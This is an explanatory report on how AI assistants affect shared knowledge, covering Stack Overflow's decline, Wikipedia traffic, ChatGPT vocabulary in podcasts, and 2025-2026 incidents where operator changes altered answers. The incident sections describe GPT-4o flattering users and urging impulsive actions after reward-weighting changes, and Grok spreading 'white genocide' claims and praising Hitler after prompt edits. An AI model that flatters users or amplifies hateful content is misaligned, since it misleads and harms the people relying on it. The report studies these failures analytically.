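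Strict moderation, which many users blame for the decline, may explain why people left so readily once they had an alternative. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts from new users were closed, got no response or received unexplained negative scores. But moderation can't explain a sudden break at the end of 2022, because it was already strict when the site still received more than a million questions a year.

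Stack Overflow also banned AI-written posts on December 5, 2022, according to *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026). The ban could have exaggerated ChatGPT's effect if moderators mistook many human posts for AI text and deleted them. AI posts that moderators missed would have hidden part of the fall in human posts.

The pattern across programming languages is harder to explain without AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found larger falls for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, which appeared most often in ChatGPT's training data. Burtch and colleagues found the same for topics with plenty of public code. A general dislike of the moderators would not obviously drive away Python users faster than users of obscure languages.

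The case for a large effect in the first six months is therefore strong. There is no comparable estimate for the collapse since then, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had no unaffected sites to compare once good assistants became available in Russia and China and became capable at mathematics. Developers' reports fit the same explanation. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In the company's 2026 survey, 64% said they visited the site less often for simple questions (Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026)).

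### Which questions disappeared

ChatGPT did not simply reduce the number of low-quality posts, which would have mattered less. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at the votes each post had received after five weeks. The share of questions with negative scores stayed flat, and answers showed no change.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the difficulty of questions, which votes do not measure. It used an AI model to classify 54,600 questions, mainly about Python, posted between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex, according to a measure that does not depend on the AI model's judgment.

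Difficult questions have declined by a smaller proportion than easy ones, but most of them have disappeared too. Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes is based on shares of a shrinking total. The site received about 109,000 questions in November 2022 and roughly 4,000 in December 2025. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,000.

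A study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* found that in the months after ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. This increase cannot have lasted, because the site received fewer questions than that in total in September 2026.

Studies also differ on who is leaving. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by about 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts by people with some experience fell by more than 20%. A later University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).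 Newcomers may have left first and experts later, but the studies also used different comparisons and definitions of experience.

None of this shows that programmers know less. A developer who gets a correct answer in seconds may solve more problems than before, and the old answers are still online. Stack Overflow's management argues that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". The argument is stronger for old problems than for new ones. When a software update breaks a popular solution, someone can add a warning to a public page, but a wrong answer in a private chat stays uncorrected.

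Public discussion may be shrinking in other places where programmers work together. *Coding Alone?* (2026) followed individual developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that their output had become less closely linked to their participation in public exchanges such as reviews and comments. Contact with new people and across projects declined less than other kinds of contact.

Knowledge-collapse models predict that people will contribute less as assistants improve, and the evidence from Stack Overflow is consistent with this. Their later prediction, that shared knowledge will become so poor that decisions suffer, remains untested. Programming may also be one of the fields least at risk, because an AI model can learn from running code and seeing whether it works, but cannot check a fact about local history that way.

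### Why Reddit did not shrink

Burtch and colleagues also examined Reddit forums on the same programming topics and found no decline in posting around ChatGPT's launch compared with the same months a year earlier. They attribute this to Reddit's "social fabric", meaning that people visit partly for each other's company, which an assistant replaces less easily than help with code.

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure social ties. Reddit differs from Stack Overflow in other ways, such as allowing open-ended questions that Stack Overflow's moderators would close. A fairer test would compare forums that have similar rules and topics but differ in how well their members know each other.

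Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the links in its search results, may also have helped Reddit, which they often cite. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes research from 2026 in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. An AI product can therefore send people to a community as well as away from it. However, comment counts are an imperfect measure of human participation, since some comments come from undisclosed AI accounts like those of the Zurich researchers.

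### Wikipedia's missing readers

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It named AI search and social platforms as likely causes.

Wikipedia's human readership is hard to measure partly because some bots look like people. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that unusually high traffic around May 2025 had looked human but came from bots built to avoid detection. The Wikimedia Foundation improved its detection and reclassified the traffic from March through August. If the 2024 figures still count similar bots as people, the 8% decline overstates the loss of human readers.

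Counting bot views as human can cause large errors in estimates of Wikipedia's readership. According to Pew Research Center, bots viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, while human views averaged about 185 billion a year over the past decade. Counting a tenth of those bot views as human would raise the human total for an average year by almost 5%.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan isolated the effect of AI Overviews by using the dates when Google introduced them. Google began showing them by default to Americans in May 2024, but not to readers in Germany or France at any point that year. The researchers took about 500,000 articles that existed in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French, and counted each version's visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024.

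After the launch, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.5% relative to the German versions and 4.8% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the entire fall, their search visits dropped by about 13%. But readers in other countries that received AI Overviews during 2024 probably account for some of the fall.

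Because the researchers compared language versions of the same article, a worldwide loss of interest in a subject cannot explain the result, though a change that affected only English readers could. They found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened in March, which makes it less likely that a decline was already under way. The result remains statistically significant only if other influences on English traffic after the launch were at most 35% to 40% as large as the biggest unexplained change before it. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a much larger fall of 16.5%, so the size of the estimated effect depends on the comparison language.

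PPC Land describes a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which Google's AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8% and did not measurably improve how people rated their searches. Google, however, argues that AI Overviews make searching easier and send users to helpful pages, which could increase traffic overall. It may still be right that the people who do click through are more interested in what they find.

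These figures do not measure how much of Wikipedia's 8% decline is due to AI. The 5% applies only to visits from search engines in 2024 and to one Google feature, while the 8% covers all human views a year later. Direct use of chatbots and the move to social video could both add to the loss. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found slight declines in views of some science articles in late 2024 but did not determine whether they were connected to language models. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which covers 25 years of English Wikipedia, also treats the direct effect as uncertain.

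Someone who wants the year of a battle can learn it from a correct summary without visiting the article, but is then less likely to see the article's warning that historians dispute the date. To find out whether people end up less well informed, researchers would have to test what readers know after searching with and without the summary.

### Volunteer editors

Wikipedia depends on some of its readers becoming editors. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation warned that if visits decline, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content" and donations could fall too, according to Dataconomy. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience gives people more reason to contribute.

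Direct evidence that Wikipedia editing has fallen is limited. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT wrote on the same subject with articles that did not. Among newly created, popular articles, the similar ones lost more views and edits after ChatGPT's launch. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the evidence on editing as weaker than the evidence on views.

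This comparison rules out causes that affected all of Wikipedia equally, such as a change in its overall popularity. But the articles most similar to ChatGPT's text are probably those on well-documented, settled subjects, which may need less editing after their first months anyway. The finding also covers only one group of articles, so it does not show that Wikipedia as a whole is losing editors.

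AI can also change the work of the editors who remain. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* summarizes interviews in which editors and experts expected writing tools to make editors more productive but also to spread misinformation. Wikipedia tested its own AI summaries but paused the experiment because volunteers complained.

### ChatGPT's words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", much more often than people did. These words soon became more common in scientific writing, but authors may just have been pasting in AI text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for the words in speech instead in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended the work with podcasts up to April 2026.

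Researchers first had GPT models edit texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, to see which words the models added. They then transcribed podcasts and used software to keep only unscripted conversations, which left 824,634 episodes. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words that ChatGPT did not favor and whose use had followed a similar path before its release.

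In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight decrease. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

An older trend is unlikely to explain the rise, because the same test found none at 28 earlier dates. Transcription errors are also an unlikely cause, since the researchers used the same software for every year. But the filter for unscripted speech was only about 90% accurate, so some speakers may have read from AI-written notes. Others may have said "delve" while discussing how often ChatGPT uses it.

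In an experiment with 496 people, a short chat with a chatbot changed the words they later used. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the chatbot's pattern. The researchers compare this effect to the way people pick up words from each other. Because the experiment had only one session, it can't show how long the effect lasts.

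The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. By then people had learned to associate the word with AI, and newer models used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "showcase", have stayed more common.

Yakura and colleagues worry that a few AI companies could make language more uniform, an effect that laboratory studies have found in stories and ideas. But they found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids, so speakers seem to have added words without dropping others. The study covers English-language podcasters, who are not typical speakers. Also, picking up an assistant's vocabulary does not mean adopting its opinions.

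### Estimating how much text AI writes

The same favorite words can be used to estimate how much of a large body of text comes from AI. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human reviews and 11% of AI-written ones. If it now appears in 3% of all reviews, the AI-written share is

(3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 20%

This method does not require identifying individual AI-written reviews, but it assumes that people and models use words at constant rates, and the podcast study shows that both change. If human writers used the word 44% more often, as podcasters did with "delve", it would appear in 1.44% of human reviews and the estimate would fall to about 16%. If developers had trained newer models to use the word in only 6% of reviews, the true share would be 40%. Published percentages are therefore most reliable for the months just after ChatGPT's release, when one model dominated and people had not yet copied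 its vocabulary.

Checking posts one at a time has a different weakness, because even a low false-positive rate produces many errors when most posts are human. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 forum posts, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human posts. It will flag 45 AI posts and about 48 human ones. Counting every flagged post as AI would put the AI share at 9% instead of 5%, and a moderator who deleted them all would remove more human posts than AI posts.

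## Incidents in which one change altered many answers

In 2025, OpenAI and xAI each made changes that altered their assistants' answers to many people at once, then reversed them within days. An assistant's operator, the company or agency that runs it, can change its answers by training the model further or by editing its system prompt, the written instructions the model receives with each conversation. Editing the prompt is much faster because it requires no training, and users usually cannot see the prompt.

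### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday, the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the sycophantic model for up to five days.

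The cause was how OpenAI scored answers during reinforcement learning. The company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and the weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes, including some to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

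A modest change in the weight that training gives to user ratings can reverse which answer it favors, even if nobody meant to reward flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer correcting the user scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the correction scores higher. If both signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer takes the lead once user ratings carry more than a third of the weight.

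OpenAI's testing missed the problem partly because none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. But thumbs-up ratings had probably helped cause the problem, so a test that relied partly on such ratings was unlikely to reveal it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called that decision wrong.

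The company then said it would test for sycophancy before each release and would block a launch over behavior problems, even when user ratings looked good. It also promised to give more weight to its expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes, since it had not announced this one. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to focus on long-term satisfaction. That focus may help reduce flattery that people soon find tiresome, but it would do less about an assistant that keeps confirming a false belief, because the user could remain satisfied for years.

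This explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to check it. It is still fairly credible, because OpenAI admits in it to overruling a warning.

### Grok's failures in 2025

xAI's assistant Grok answers in public when people tag it in a post on X, so its mistakes also reach people who never asked it anything. In February 2025, users found that its instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts. An xAI engineer said an employee had added the instruction on their own initiative, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

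On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service, according to Newsday (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, got one of these replies after posting a photo from a dog show and asking whether it was true. There is no evidence of a genocide of white South Africans, but Grok presented the claim as debatable. In at least one reply, it added that South African courts and officials had called the idea "imagined".

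Golbeck concluded that someone had written the topic into Grok's instructions, because a chatbot's replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. xAI confirmed this the next day in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The company said an unauthorized change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The replies continued for a few hours, and xAI fixed the prompt the same day. The statement omits the employee's identity, the motive and the wording of the instruction. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

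Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly brought back some outdated instructions. xAI noticed the replies the next morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours before the company took Grok's public replies offline.

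To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and checked how the replies changed, much as Tsirtsis and colleagues later did with the "Explain this post" button. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said that together these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to reinforce any hateful views already in a thread, which is in effect sycophancy toward a whole conversation.

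An earlier change may also have contributed. Czopek reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI did not mention this line in the explanation that Engadget quotes. The worst posts came just after the July 7 update, which supports xAI's account, but the two sets of instructions could have acted together. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but that can only be part of the explanation, since Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting.

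The incident then affected later answers. Grok 4, released on July 9, had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler". When people asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI addressed both problems by editing the prompt again, and Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement about them.

### Answers that changed in 2026

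On September 29, 2026, the Trump administration launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the federal government. At first, the chatbot contradicted several of the president's claims, such as the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 election. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the chatbot began declining to answer questions about that election and about his impeachments and felony convictions (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*).

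The change affected users unevenly. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) writes that Axios reporters in different places asked the chatbot the same questions the next morning, and some got answers while others got refusals. By that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those it gave at launch. The chatbot also kept correcting Trump on other subjects. On the day it refused to discuss past elections, it rejected the claim that inflation under Joe Biden had been the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

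Fortune's headline blames the White House for the refusals, but The Straits Times reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that there could be harmless explanations. The questions may be so close to the limit of what the chatbot treats as political that whether it refuses varies by chance. The site also uses two models, Google's Gemini and Grok, which may apply that limit differently, and it can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, also thought chance was possible, but said the hidden rules might be steering answers toward what the president or his party wants.

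Repeated testing could have helped distinguish between these explanations. If the refusals were due to chance, their share should stay about the same from hour to hour, but a new instruction should make it rise suddenly. A few screenshots from each morning and afternoon cannot show which happened. The cause matters more on a government site than on most others because its answers carry official authority. The next version, due in early 2027, will also let people complete forms and applications.

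Google made a less conspicuous change to its search AI. Around February 2, 2026, while States United was auditing the AI's answers about elections, lists of links began to replace the written summaries, apparently more often for election questions than for others. When the auditors asked the AI why, its answer gave both accuracy and making money from AI search as reasons. A model's answer is poor evidence of its maker's reasons, so the purpose of the change remains unknown.

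### What the incidents leave unknown

None of these reports establishes how many people saw the altered answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, but a user who asked for a recipe that weekend may have noticed nothing. The reports on Grok give times and examples but no reader numbers.

In August 2024, five US secretaries of state complained that Grok had repeated false election information for ten days before X corrected it. Only paying subscribers could use Grok then, but the officials said its false answers had spread to other social networks and reached millions of people, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot*. Even if that figure is right, it does not measure how many of those people believed what they read.

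In a trial before the April release, OpenAI gave some users the new version and others the old one. If it had assigned them at random and asked both groups about their opinions and plans a week later, it could have estimated how the sycophantic version changed those opinions and plans. The measures it describes (ratings, preferences and usage) show only whether people liked the model.

Known incidents are also likely to be the obvious ones. Users noticed within hours that Grok was answering questions about baseball with claims about South Africa. OpenAI took about three days to recognize a change in ChatGPT's manner, even while it was monitoring the release. Researchers found the slant in "Explain this post" only by comparing more than a thousand claims. The obvious failures may also be less persuasive, since readers can tell from an absurd reply that something is wrong. Known incidents therefore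 provide little evidence about slight changes that nobody noticed.

### Who must answer for such effects in the European Union

Two European laws could hold operators responsible. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users must also look for and reduce "systemic risks", undergo independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, minors, and physical or mental well-being.

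Tsirtsis and colleagues name X and LinkedIn as platforms with these duties, so AI features on those sites are the clearest case. A standalone assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to classify. The duties apply only to services that have a large audience and count as a platform or a search engine. ChatGPT resembles a search engine when it looks up web pages, but much less when it drafts a letter or advises someone about a quarrel.

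The AI Act applies to AI models and systems themselves. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and tell developers who build on it what the model can and cannot do. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a subtle slant in AI-edited posts nevertheless remains legal. They make the following points about the two laws:

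- The systemic risks in the AI Act include illegal, false or discriminatory content that spreads widely. A post that an AI has made slightly more favorable to gun control is none of these.
- The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended use is to influence an election or how people vote. A button that improves posts has no such purpose, whatever its effects.
- Duties to label AI-generated text apply mainly to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
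- The Digital Services Act does mention public debate and elections, but no one has yet proved that slanted editing harms them, so judges might not accept it as a systemic risk.

The last point is the least settled. Harm to public debate may not require a false statement, and Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that evidence of a causal effect could change the legal position. A preamble to the AI Act also mentions "harmful bias" with risks to society, which gives regulators some basis for an argument.

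These laws would apply more easily to the incidents of 2025 than to a subtle slant. Grok's posts praising Hitler could count as illegal content or as a threat to fundamental rights, and an assistant that encourages impulsive actions could harm mental well-being. But Grok's failures came from instructions, which a company can change at any time, so a provider could evaluate its model thoroughly before release and still miss the effect of a sentence that someone adds to the prompt months later.

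Enforcement is also uncertain. Tsirtsis and colleagues point to opposition from large technology companies and cite a report that all the platforms had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' access to data.

### What researchers may ask for

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest platforms and search engines so that they can detect and understand systemic risks and judge whether the company's countermeasures work. For an incident like Grok's in July 2025, useful data would include when each version of the instructions was active and how often people viewed each reply, which would let researchers measure the incident's reach instead of guessing at it.

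Researchers studying opinion bias may have to argue that it is a systemic risk before they get the data they may need to prove it. The right to data for *detecting* risks could solve this problem if regulators interpret it to include suspected risks. To measure changes in belief, researchers would still have to survey people who saw the altered answers and similar people who did not.
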